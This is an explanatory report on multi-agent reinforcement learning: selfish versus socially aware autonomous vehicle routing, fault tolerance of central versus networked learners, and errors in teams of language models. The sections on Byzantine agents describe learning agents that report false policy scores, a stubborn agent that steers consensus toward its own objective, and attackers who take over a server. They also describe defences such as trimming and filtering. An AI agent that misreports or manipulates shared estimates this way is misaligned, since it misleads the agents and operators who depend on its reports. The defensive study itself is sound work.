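Benjamin notes that the social optimum is the same as the best equilibrium in all six tasks. Agents in such tasks may fail to coordinate, but once they reach the best outcome, none can gain by leaving it. The experiments therefore do not test what happens when individual interest and collective welfare conflict, as they do on Pigou's roads.

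Individual interest and collective welfare don't conflict in the spreading tasks because the reward is logarithmic. When a small share δ of the population joins a cell that already holds a share s, each agent there loses about δ/s in reward. Since a share s of the population is affected, the total loss is about δ, whether the cell is crowded or nearly empty. An agent therefore reduces the reward of others by the same total amount wherever it goes, and taking this loss into account would not change its choice. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, a driver delays others by a total of x on the narrow road and not at all on the wide one.

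Another experiment suggests that selfishness did little harm in these tasks. When all agents trained on their own rewards instead of the average, networked agents' returns fell only slightly. The central agent did much worse in "target selection", probably because it lost information about how the other 499 agents were doing. Benjamin also found no consistent difference in welfare between the game and control versions of the tasks.

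### Learning vehicles and human drivers

Traffic studies test conflicts of interest. In experiments with *RouteRL* (2025), a framework for simulating route choice, learning vehicles in a model of Cologne arrived faster than human drivers and could make the humans' trips longer.

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different objective reduces this harm. They simulated the road networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. At first, every driver was human and learned from repeated daily trips. Some then switched to autonomous vehicles, which kept the same departure times and destinations but used reinforcement learning to choose routes. The remaining humans stopped learning and chose routes with fixed probabilities.

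The reward of each autonomous vehicle i was

r_i = −e_i − β m_i

where e_i is its own travel time and m_i is the delay that it causes to all other vehicles. To measure this delay, the researchers simulated the same day again without the vehicle and compared everyone else's travel times. With β = 0, the vehicle is selfish.

When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt were autonomous and selfish, the travel times of other vehicles rose by 1.7%, compared with 1.1% when the social term was included. With the social term, the autonomous vehicles also had shorter trips, and the average for the whole system improved. The pattern held in both cities and with different shares of autonomous vehicles. A higher weight on other vehicles' delay could help the human drivers further, but it could also lengthen the autonomous vehicles' trips and worsen the system's average, much as a large β does on Pigou's roads.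 The effects are small, and real effects could differ because the human drivers could not respond to the new traffic.

One reason vehicles gained by being less selfish is that they also delay each other. Another is that the social reward can make learning easier, as Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) found in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They used a small two-route network in which the equilibrium was already the social optimum. Selfish vehicles should therefore have done as well as social ones, but they failed to reach that optimum.

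This earlier study also varied the objective and the learning method separately. IDQN and UCB are independent learning methods, while MAPPO trains agents with a central critic. The table shows average travel times in seconds at the end of training, without random variation in traffic.

| Learning method | Selfish reward: autonomous vehicles | Selfish reward: humans | Social reward: autonomous vehicles | Social reward: humans |
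|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB (independent) | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| IDQN (independent) | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |
| MAPPO (central critic) | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |

With a selfish reward, the central critic gave the shortest average trips for both groups. Changing the reward had a larger effect than changing the method, even though this network had no lasting conflict of interest. The new reward saved human drivers between 13 and 19 seconds, whichever method the vehicles used, and the drivers' average times under the three methods then differed by less than a second.

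The choice of objective can affect which architectures are practical. A vehicle can measure its own travel time, but it cannot rerun a day of traffic with itself removed, which the social reward requires. Calculating that reward for 400 autonomous vehicles over 10,000 days of training would take four million extra simulations. In the 2026 study, Psarou and colleagues ran fewer simulations by calculating the social reward only for the vehicles whose route choices had the largest effect on total travel time, and achieved similar results.

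Even so, someone has to run the simulations with data on all the other vehicles' trips, so vehicles that each update their own policy would still depend on a central party for their rewards. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) note in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* that centralisation can help vehicles learn good routes in some cases, but raises privacy concerns because it can expose where people are travelling.

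## When a learner, a link or a server fails

Vehicles that need a central simulation to calculate their rewards stop learning when the simulation stops, but they can keep driving because each one carries its latest policy. If the server also drives the vehicles, as in the earlier example of a city that depends on one server, a server failure stops both learning and driving.

Independent and networked agents act and learn on their own machines, so the failure of one machine cannot stop the whole fleet from acting or learning. How well they cope with smaller faults depends on the type of fault.

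### Four kinds of fault

A learner can miss an update, messages can get lost, an agent can break down while acting, and untrained agents can join the population. The table gives the immediate effect of each fault when every agent carries its own copy of a policy.

| Fault | Central-agent learning | Independent learning | Networked learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner misses an update | Nobody improves in that iteration | That agent falls behind | That agent can adopt a neighbour's update |
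| Messages get lost | Agents keep their old policy | No effect | Policies spread more slowly, and agents have fewer to choose from |
| An acting agent breaks down | Learning stops if it is the representative agent | That agent stops learning | That agent stops learning and passing on policies |
| Untrained agents arrive | They act untrained until they receive a copy | Each learns from scratch | They can adopt trained policies from neighbours |

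If a network loses all its messages, its agents become independent learners. A central-agent population has no such fallback, because only the representative agent learns.

In a large population of interchangeable agents, one breakdown hardly changes the environment for the rest. If one robot in 300 stops moving, the share of the fleet at any street corner changes by at most a third of a percentage point. The robot's place in the network may matter more. In the earlier example of five robots in a line, losing the middle robot splits the rest into two pairs. Both pairs keep learning, so the middle robot is not a single point of failure, but a good policy found by one pair can no longer reach the other. On a grid, a policy can usually take another route around a failed robot.

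### When half the updates fail

Suppose every learner has a 50% chance of missing its update in each iteration. Over 200 iterations, a central learner completes about 100 updates, and no agent improves in the other 100 iterations. Independent agents also complete about 100 updates each. About half of them update in any iteration, so the population never stalls completely, but an agent that misses an update cannot catch up. Some agents may complete 90 updates and others 110, which adds to their policy divergence.

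A networked agent with four neighbours chooses among five policies, including its own. The chance that none of the five was updated in the current iteration is 0.5^5, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the agent can adopt an updated policy and start the next iteration from it, so missed updates need not accumulate.

Even with a new policy in range, the network provides redundancy only if new policies tend to score higher than old ones and agents prefer high scores. If agents choose at random, the policy each adopts has a 50% chance of being new, the same as without communication. In Benjamin and Abate's tabular experiments, the rising temperature made adoption nearly random only in about the last 30 iterations.

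Benjamin and Abate tested missed updates in the two tabular games on the small grid. They point out that agents may keep time by their own clocks, so an agent may have to act again before it has finished its update. In the test, a missed update wasted a whole iteration of learning, because the algorithm empties the replay buffer and resets the Q-values before the next iteration. A real learner could keep the unfinished work and complete it later.

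In "cluster", the central-agent population learned more slowly with failures than without them, and the networked agents outperformed it. Without failures, the two had performed about equally well at every broadcast radius except the smallest. Independent agents again hardly learned. In "target agreement", networked agents at every radius outperformed independent ones and learned faster than the central-agent population for long periods. Independent agents converged even more slowly than usual.

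The networked agents had far more than four neighbours. When 250 agents are spread evenly over 64 cells, even a corner cell and the two cells next to it together hold about a dozen agents. The chance that none of them has a new policy is about 1 in 4,000. At the largest radius, the failures still left agents about 125 new policies to compare, instead of 250. With perfect scores, this lowers the expected gain from choosing the best one only from 2.8 to about 2.6 standard deviations.

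The test was mild in one respect, because the central learner had a 50% chance of working in each iteration, whatever had happened in the one before. A permanent failure would have ended learning for everyone, whereas if half of the networked learners had failed permanently, the other 125 would still have produced new policies.

### When nine in ten links fail

Benjamin tested how lost messages affected the same 500 agents in the six cooperative tasks. Every link had a 90% chance of failing, including the one between the central learner and the rest of the population. If that link carries the policy to everyone at once, as Benjamin's description suggests, the population received only about 15 new policies in 150 iterations.

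The central-agent population now learned more slowly even in "cluster", where it had been most competitive. Networked agents performed almost as well as without failures in all six tasks. Differences between radii were clearest in "shape formation", in which agents must spread around a ring. Agents with the smallest radius, 0.2 times the grid's diagonal, earned less than before, probably because they received too few messages to behave much differently from independent learners. Agents with several of the larger radii appeared to earn slightly more than before, although the differences were not significant. Benjamin suggests that the failures preserved useful differences between policies.

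The networked populations' results also seemed to vary less from run to run, at least in "cluster", "target selection", "disperse" and "target coverage". With most links down, neither very good nor very bad policies could spread quickly. The central-agent population's results still varied widely, because every policy that got through went to all the agents, whatever its quality.

When 90% of messages are lost, agents lose much less than 90% of the benefit of choosing between policies. At a radius of 0.2, an agent in a scattered population has about 100 others in range, so it still receives about ten policies. With perfect scores, an agent that chooses the best of these and its own gets more than 60% of the gain available without failures. At the largest radius, an agent receives about 50 policies and keeps about three-quarters of the gain.

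A sparse network would be less robust. At the same failure rate, a robot with four neighbours would receive nothing in 66% of communication rounds. The central learner's result also depends on how it responds to a lost message. If it could send its broadcast ten times, at least one attempt would succeed in 65% of iterations, rising to 99% with 44 attempts.

### When 50 agents become 250

To test population growth, Benjamin and Abate began with 50 agents on the 8×8 grid and added 200 more during training, so four-fifths of the enlarged population was untrained. In "cluster", the newcomers arrived at iteration 300, when the temperature was still about a millionth, so networked newcomers almost always adopted the highest-scoring policy in range.

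In that game, networked agents at every radius did about as well as or better than the central-agent population, and much better than independent agents. The independent agents' return rose when the newcomers arrived because the game rewards agents for sharing a cell, not because the agents had learned. An agent wandering in a population of 50 shares its cell with 0.8 others on average, compared with 3.9 in one of 250.

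"Target agreement" was a clearer test because the independent agents had made some progress that the newcomers could disrupt. The newcomers seriously set back the independent agents' learning. Networked populations recovered quickly, and the one with the largest radius showed no disturbance. The central-agent population took much longer to recover.

This last result is surprising because a central learner can send its policy to every newcomer after the next update. The likely reason is that the central agent first spends an iteration learning among 200 untrained agents, and then everyone receives its update, even if it is poor. Networked agents learn under the same conditions but can choose the update with the highest score. An operator could avoid much of the problem by copying a trained policy onto each new robot before its first trip.

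Benjamin lists further tests as future work. The experiments covered growth and missed updates only in games with tables, and lost links only in cooperative tasks with neural networks. None tested agents that break down while acting.

### A crawler with failed suckers

Gagliardi and Seminara (2025), in *Learning to crawl*, studied such breakdowns and found that central control had an advantage. They simulated an octopus-inspired crawler with 12 suckers in a line, joined by springs. A wave of contraction passes through the springs from tail to head, and each sucker can either grip the ground or let go. The crawler moves forward if the suckers grip at the right moments, and the reward depends on its speed.

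In one version, each sucker is an independent learner with its own Q-table. It senses only whether each spring next to it is compressed or stretched. A sucker in the middle has four states and two actions. In another version, one control centre senses all 11 springs and controls all 12 suckers, so its table has 2^11 × 2^12 entries, or about 8.4 million. Gagliardi and Seminara also tried two control centres with six suckers each, which reduced each table to 2,048 entries. The crawler with one centre was about 17% faster than the one with independent suckers, but training a single centre failed when the crawler had more than 15 suckers.

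After training, the researchers froze the best policy for each version and made some suckers grip or let go at random. When one randomly chosen sucker failed at each step, the crawlers with central control lost less than 10% of their speed, compared with about 20% for those with separate control. The head was the most important sucker. When it failed throughout the test, the crawler with fully separate control lost 60% of its speed, while the one with two control centres lost less than 20%, the smallest loss of any version.

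Gagliardi and Seminara suggest that central policies tolerate failures better because they respond to many springs at once, while an independent sucker responds only to the springs beside it. Central learning also found many policies that worked nearly as well as the best one. Of the 500 policies the researchers recorded for the single control centre, 116 were the best policy and the other 384 were only slightly slower. With separate control, some alternatives hardly moved the crawler.

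These results are compatible with those of Benjamin and Abate, because a failed sucker and a failed learner require different remedies. The crawler needs a controller that can sense the effect and adjust the other suckers, while the population needs another source of updates. The crawler had finished learning before any sucker failed, and its control centre always worked. If a single centre failed, all 12 suckers would lose their controller at once.

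The crawler's advantage also came from central control during execution, which central-agent learning does not provide. Agents in a central-agent population act on their own observations, so no controller can reassign their work when one breaks down. A server that directed every delivery robot could send another robot to collect a broken one's parcel. This would be easier than replacing the crawler's head, whose job no other sucker can do, because the robots are interchangeable.

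### Standby learners

Benjamin and Abate describe a central coordinator as a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Engineers can remove the single point of failure with standby servers and checkpoints. A checkpoint saves the policy and everything else a learner needs to continue, so a standby server can resume from it when the main server fails.

Suppose a fleet has ten learners, each able to replace the others, and each misses half of its updates. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in a thousand iterations (0.5^10). Real servers should fail far less often. A server that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year, while two such servers that fail independently are both down for about 53 minutes.

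The policies in these experiments are small enough that checkpoints need very little storage. Even the neural network for the 100×100 grid takes up less than 200 kilobytes. Spare machines and the system that detects a failure and switches to a replacement cost more. If two servers lose contact but keep running, both may take over and send the robots different policies. A replacement also has to repeat any work done since the last checkpoint, which is half an hour's work on average if the server saves one every hour. Running all ten learners continuously avoids this delay but requires ten times the computation.

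The experiments do not compare networked learning with a central system of this kind. The central learner in the 50% test was a single agent with no replacement. Benjamin and Abate note that if a different agent's policy spreads through the whole network in each iteration, the result is like central learning with a changing central agent. The fairer central learner suggested earlier, which can choose from every agent's update, would almost never have stalled with 250 agents learning.

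The tests are therefore good evidence that a network handles failures better than one unprotected learner, but they provide little evidence about a well-protected central service. A network would still be simpler in that its agents exchange policies in the same way whether or not a learner has failed, so the system does not have to detect the failure or appoint a replacement.

### Faults with a common cause

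The calculations for neighbours and standby learners assume that failures are independent. But machines that share software, a power supply or a mobile network often fail together. Even the missed deadlines that Benjamin and Abate describe may have a common cause. If all the robots have the same processor and amount of data, a deadline that is too short for one is probably too short for all.

Suppose a shared fault stops every learner in 10% of iterations. In the remaining iterations, learners fail independently, at a rate that keeps each learner's overall chance of failure at 50%.

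| Number of learners | Chance that all fail, independent faults | Chance that all fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 250 | Almost zero | 10.0% |

Adding learners cannot reduce the risk below 10%, whether they join a network or serve as backups for a central server. Reducing it further requires learners that do not share the fault, such as machines with different software or separate power supplies.

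A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out both traffic signals and cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It affected Waymo's whole robotaxi fleet, and cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before they proceed.

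In a blog post quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. However, the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some replies. The company then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. It also announced a software update to help the cars cross such junctions more decisively.

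A shared service can fail in this way without crashing. Suppose it can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 8. If it receives 30 a minute for an hour, it builds up a backlog of 1,200. When requests return to normal, it can clear only 2 extra requests a minute, so the backlog lasts another 10 hours. A standby server that takes over only after a crash would not help, because the service is still running.

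The stoppage is evidence about how the fleet operated rather than how it learned, because the cars already had a trained driving system and the delays arose when some of them needed outside confirmation to use it. A fleet that trained its policies through a network could still stop in the same way if its vehicles relied on a shared service while driving.

More independence between vehicles would not have solved every problem that day. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, according to the Stanford CIS commentary. That may be difficult if the company's system, including its remote assistance, treats each car separately.

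## When an agent sends false reports or a bad update spreads

A robot that breaks down may do less harm than one that keeps working but sends wrong information. Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may send anything, whether because of a fault or on purpose.

### How far one bad policy travels

Suppose one robot has a faulty sensor and learns a policy that leads it down a closed street. Under independent learning, the policy stays on that robot, which can harm the others only by getting in their way.

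In a central-agent population, the faulty sensor affects the policy only if it belongs to the representative agent. If it does, all 300 robots receive the bad policy at once, and every later update uses data from the same sensor.

In a networked fleet, the bad policy usually earns a low score, and the neighbours ignore it. It spreads if its score is too high, by luck or because the robot misreports it. When the temperature is close to zero, it can reach the whole fleet within a number of rounds equal to the network diameter, which is 33 for the earlier 15-by-20 grid.

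### False scores

Robots that adopt their neighbours' policies do not check the scores reported for those policies. Suppose a robot chooses among five policies. Four have honest scores of 8, and the fifth comes from a neighbour that reports a false score. As in the grid games, no true score can exceed 10. The table gives the chance that the robot adopts the fifth policy.

| Temperature | Liar reports 1,000 | Liar reports 10 |
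|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 20% |

A high temperature does not help if the liar can report any number. Rejecting impossible scores helps only when the temperature is also high, but then the robots choose policies almost at random and lose most of the benefit of comparing them. In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, the temperature was close to zero early in training, when a liar could have the most effect with a believable score.

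Honest robots also pass the false score on, but it lasts only one iteration because every robot retests its policy in the next. With fixed links and one communication round per iteration, a liar in the middle of the 15-by-20 grid can mislead its four neighbours in every iteration, but robots farther away receive the policy only with an honest score. Extra rounds help honest robots agree, but they also let the liar mislead more robots. Its reach grows to 12 robots with two rounds, 60 with five, and the whole fleet with 17.

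Whether an agent has a reason to lie depends on the task. Benjamin focuses on games in which agents earn more by following the same strategy, so they benefit from sharing good policies. But if a selfish robot at the bridge misled the other 299 into taking the road, it would cross in 4 seconds instead of 20 minutes.

In the thesis, Benjamin warns that malfunctioning or hostile agents could distort the outcome by broadcasting false policy information, but does not determine how many agents or how much false information this would take. For a defence, Benjamin suggests starting from earlier work on "power regularisation", which aims to limit the harm that misaligned agents can do through communication.

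A robot could also run its own test of the highest-scoring policy before adopting it. In the neural-network experiments, this would add 20 steps to an iteration of about 70. But a good policy can fail a short test. In "target agreement" on the largest grid, even a perfect policy would usually fail, because most agents start too far from a corner.

### An agent that sends but does not listen

Networks that average value estimates have a different weakness, which an agent can exploit without sending an unusual number. In Zhang and colleagues' method, agents with different rewards average their critics' parameters to learn what is good for the whole team. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies the effect of one agent that sends its parameters as usual but ignores everyone else's.

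The earlier example of three robots in a line shows the effect. They start with values of 3, 6 and 0, and honest averaging brings them all towards 3. If the third robot keeps its value at 0, the other two also approach 0. Their values are 3.67 and 2.33 after two rounds, and 0.32 and 0.20 after twenty.

In the learning algorithm, the stubborn agent updates its estimates using only its own rewards. Figura and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to values that suit its own objective, and that averaging draws all the other agents' estimates to the same values. The others then use these estimates to improve their policies, so they serve the stubborn agent's objective while trying to help the team. The proof covers linear critics and a single stubborn agent in a network that connects all agents on average.

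The experiment used neural networks and five agents on a 6×6 grid, where each had to reach its own target cell without colliding with the others. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when everyone was honest, but when one agent was stubborn, only that agent reached its target. A robot that could transmit but not receive would have the same effect, so the problem does not require bad intentions.

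### Trimming extreme values

A common defence is to discard extreme values before averaging. Suppose a robot has a value of 4 and receives 2, 3, 5 and 100. The plain average is 22.8, but if the robot first drops the highest and lowest values, the average is 4. In general, an agent that expects at most H dishonest agents drops up to H values above its own and up to H below it. A false value can then remain only if it lies within the range of the honest ones.

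Trimming works less well when a message contains many parameters. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give an example in which three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. A dishonest agent keeps sending the same two false parameters. When the honest agents trim each parameter separately, their estimate of the average reward in the first state rises above 3, the highest reward any of them receives there. An attacker can push each parameter towards the edge of its accepted range, and the errors add up when an honest agent combines the parameters.

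Their solution reduces each message to a single number before trimming. With linear critics that share the same features, an honest update can move the parameters only along one line, which depends on the current state. Agent i therefore measures how far along this line the message from neighbour j lies:

ε_ij = φ · (ṽ_j − v_i) / (α ‖φ‖²)

Here φ is the list of features of the current state, v_i holds agent i's parameters, ṽ_j holds the parameters that neighbour j sent, and α is the learning rate. Agent i trims and averages these numbers, then moves its own parameters along the line by that average. A dishonest neighbour can still choose a false number, but it can no longer distort each parameter separately.

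The defence also needs a well-connected network, because trimming can remove honest messages. Figura and colleagues require the network to be (2H + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group. Protecting against one dishonest agent therefore requires a 3-robust network.

The street grid does not meet this condition. When a line down the middle divides the 15-by-20 grid into two halves, no robot has more than one neighbour on the other side. Each robot along the line might discard the only message it receives from across it, and the two halves could then settle on different estimates. Even if every agent can reach every other, the condition requires at least 4H + 1 agents, so fewer than a quarter can be dishonest. A fully connected fleet of 300 could tolerate 74 dishonest agents.

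If the network meets the condition, the honest agents' estimates agree and stay near the right values, and their policies end up near a local optimum. The distance from these targets depends on how much the honest agents' rewards differ, because trimming can't distinguish a false report from an honest but unusual one. For example, a robot in a district with exceptionally bad traffic may have its reports discarded. If all honest agents receive the same reward, false messages cause no lasting error in the estimates. Trimming doesn't change how dishonest agents act, so the honest agents learn the best response to a town that still contains dishonest ones. The proof assumes that the dishonest agents' behaviour eventually stabilises.

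The researchers tested a neural-network version, which the proof does not cover, on a similar five-agent task. They tried a stubborn agent, a faulty one that always sent the same parameters, and a strategic one that trained its messages to lower the others' rewards. In each case, the honest agents performed poorly without trimming but learned near-optimal policies when they trimmed the highest and lowest values. Trimming barely reduced performance when every agent was honest.

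### Filtering at a trusted server

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent learns the same task in its own copy of the environment. Agents keep their raw experience private and share only updates, such as policy gradients. A faulty agent can therefore harm the others only through the updates it shares.

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, rely on a trusted server to filter these messages. They assume that every honest gradient lies within a distance σ of the true one, so two honest gradients are never more than 2σ apart. The basic filter works as follows:

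1. The server finds all gradients that lie within 2σ of more than half of the gradients it received.
2. From these, it picks the one closest to their average.
3. It keeps every gradient within 2σ of that one and averages them.

Gradients from honest agents lie closer together when each agent collects more experience, so the server first tries a stricter limit and falls back on 2σ if too few gradients pass. With ten agents that each collect 100 episodes, the stricter limit is about half as wide as the 2σ limit. The method works as long as fewer than half of the agents are faulty.

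The experiments used ten agents, three of them faulty, on three standard control tasks. The faulty agents sent random numbers, acted at random, or sent their gradients with the sign reversed and the size multiplied by 2.5. On HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, the faults made unfiltered groups of ten perform worse than a single agent. With the filter, the group did about as well as ten honest agents. Fan and colleagues also designed an attack in which the faulty agents knew the filter's rules and sent gradients meant to just pass it. This attack made learning only slightly worse.

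### Filtering without a server

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. Each agent instead receives all the gradients, filters them and updates its own copy of the policy.

Without a server, a dishonest agent can send one gradient to half of the group and a different one to the other half, so the honest agents' policies drift apart. To counter this, the agents also exchange their updated policies over several rounds. Each round at least halves the largest distance between the policies of a large group of honest agents, so ten rounds reduce it by a factor of more than 1,000. The agents also need a common source of random numbers to decide together how much experience to collect.

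Every agent sends a message to every other agent in each round. For 300 robots, that is 89,700 messages per round, whereas a server would receive 300 and send 300. The method also tolerates faults in under a quarter of the agents, instead of under half. Agents that fail to send their updates count towards this limit, so a group of 13 can tolerate three agents that send either false updates or none.

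The table compares how many episodes each agent needs, up to constant factors, to find a policy that small changes can hardly improve. K is the number of agents and ε is the size of the remaining gradient. Jordan and colleagues also give a method that uses a server, shown in the second column.

| | Fan and colleagues, with a server | Jordan and colleagues, with a server | Jordan and colleagues, without a server |
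|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty agents tolerated | Under 1/2 | Under 1/2 | Under 1/4 |
| Episodes per agent, no faults | 1/(K^(2/3) ε^(10/3)) | 1/(K ε³) | 1/(K ε³) |
| Episodes per agent, a fixed share of faults and many agents | 1/ε^(10/3) | 1/(√K ε³) | 1/ε⁴ |
| Extra experience needed to halve ε, with faults | 10 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Removing the server does not worsen the bound when no agents are faulty. When a fixed share of agents is faulty, the bound without a server is no better than that for a single agent using an ordinary policy-gradient method, and adding agents doesn't improve it. Adding agents does help if the number of faulty agents stays fixed as the group grows.

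In experiments on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), three of the 13 agents were faulty. The method without a server still did nearly as well as an unfiltered group with no faults, and better than a single agent. Random actions by the faulty agents hardly affected even an unfiltered group on CartPole but ruined its learning on LunarLander, so a test on an easy task can make a system look safer than it is.

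### Protecting the server

A server makes filtering easier because it has all the messages at once and sends every agent the same result, so the agents don't need to establish what the others received. In both server methods, the server also collects its own experience, which faulty agents cannot influence.

All of this depends on the server being honest. An attacker who takes it over can bypass the filter and send any policy to the whole population. Standby servers protect against crashes but not against a takeover, and a replacement that starts from the last checkpoint may inherit a corrupted policy. A company that owns its whole fleet may find it easier to secure one server than 300 robots. If the robots have different owners, there may be no server that all the owners trust, which makes the extra messages easier to justify.

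These filters would not transfer easily to networked policy adoption. They discard the updates that differ most from the rest, on the assumption that honest agents send similar ones. But in policy adoption, the population gains most when one agent finds a much better policy than the others have. In the games where hardly any agent ever received a reward, the first successful policy would have looked like an outlier.

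### When every robot has the same blind spot

Many agents can also fail at the same time when all of them are honest. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of mishandling a rare event, such as a flooded underpass. If 300 robots have unrelated policies, about 30 will fail, and the chance that more than 50 fail is below one in a thousand. If they all share one policy, there is a 10% chance that all 300 drive into the water. The expected number of failures is 30 in both cases, but only the shared policy creates a realistic chance of losing the whole fleet.

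Most populations lie somewhere in between. If each of N robots fails with probability p, and any two robots' failures have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√( N p (1 − p) [ 1 + (N − 1)ρ ] )

| Correlation between robots' failures | Standard deviation for 300 robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 1 | 90 |

Even a weak correlation has a large effect, and enlarging the fleet does not remove it. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the fleet to 600 leaves the standard deviation at almost 10% of the fleet.

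This risk is the same whether a server distributed the policy or a network agreed on it. A network that stops short of agreement keeps several policies, but many of them may come from the same recent policy and share its mistakes. Independent learners have more varied policies, but they learn in the same town with the same method. If no underpass flooded during training, none of them has learned what to do when one does. Trial scores can't reveal this gap unless an underpass floods during the trial.

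With a shared policy, one correction can also fix every robot. An operator can limit the risk of a bad update by giving each new policy to ten robots first and watching them for a week. This catches common mistakes before they reach the whole fleet, but would probably miss those that appear only during a flood.

### Errors in teams of language models

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how errors grow in teams of language models. They compared ways of coordinating models that other developers had already trained, so their results concern teamwork and not learning.

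The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with tasks including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. In the "independent" teams, agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the central teams, an orchestrator model directed the other agents, dividing the work and checking the results. In the peer teams, all the agents debated with each other. The hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some messages between peers.

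| Team | Error amplification | Extra text compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% |
| Peer debate | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 285% |

Error amplification here estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce along the way. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks on average, compared with 53% for a single agent, so they failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for factors such as efficiency and overhead, error amplification was no longer significantly related to success.

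Teams with central checking did not always outperform a single agent. In financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel, the central team's average score was 81% higher than a single agent's. In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, central teams scored 50% lower than a single agent and independent teams 70% lower. On a set of command-line tasks, central teams scored 19% lower than a single agent, while independent teams scored about 2% higher.

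The main comparison tested each of nine models in each team structure, so the orchestrator usually ran on the same model as the agents whose work it checked. It could catch careless slips, but it may have missed errors that the model tends to make.
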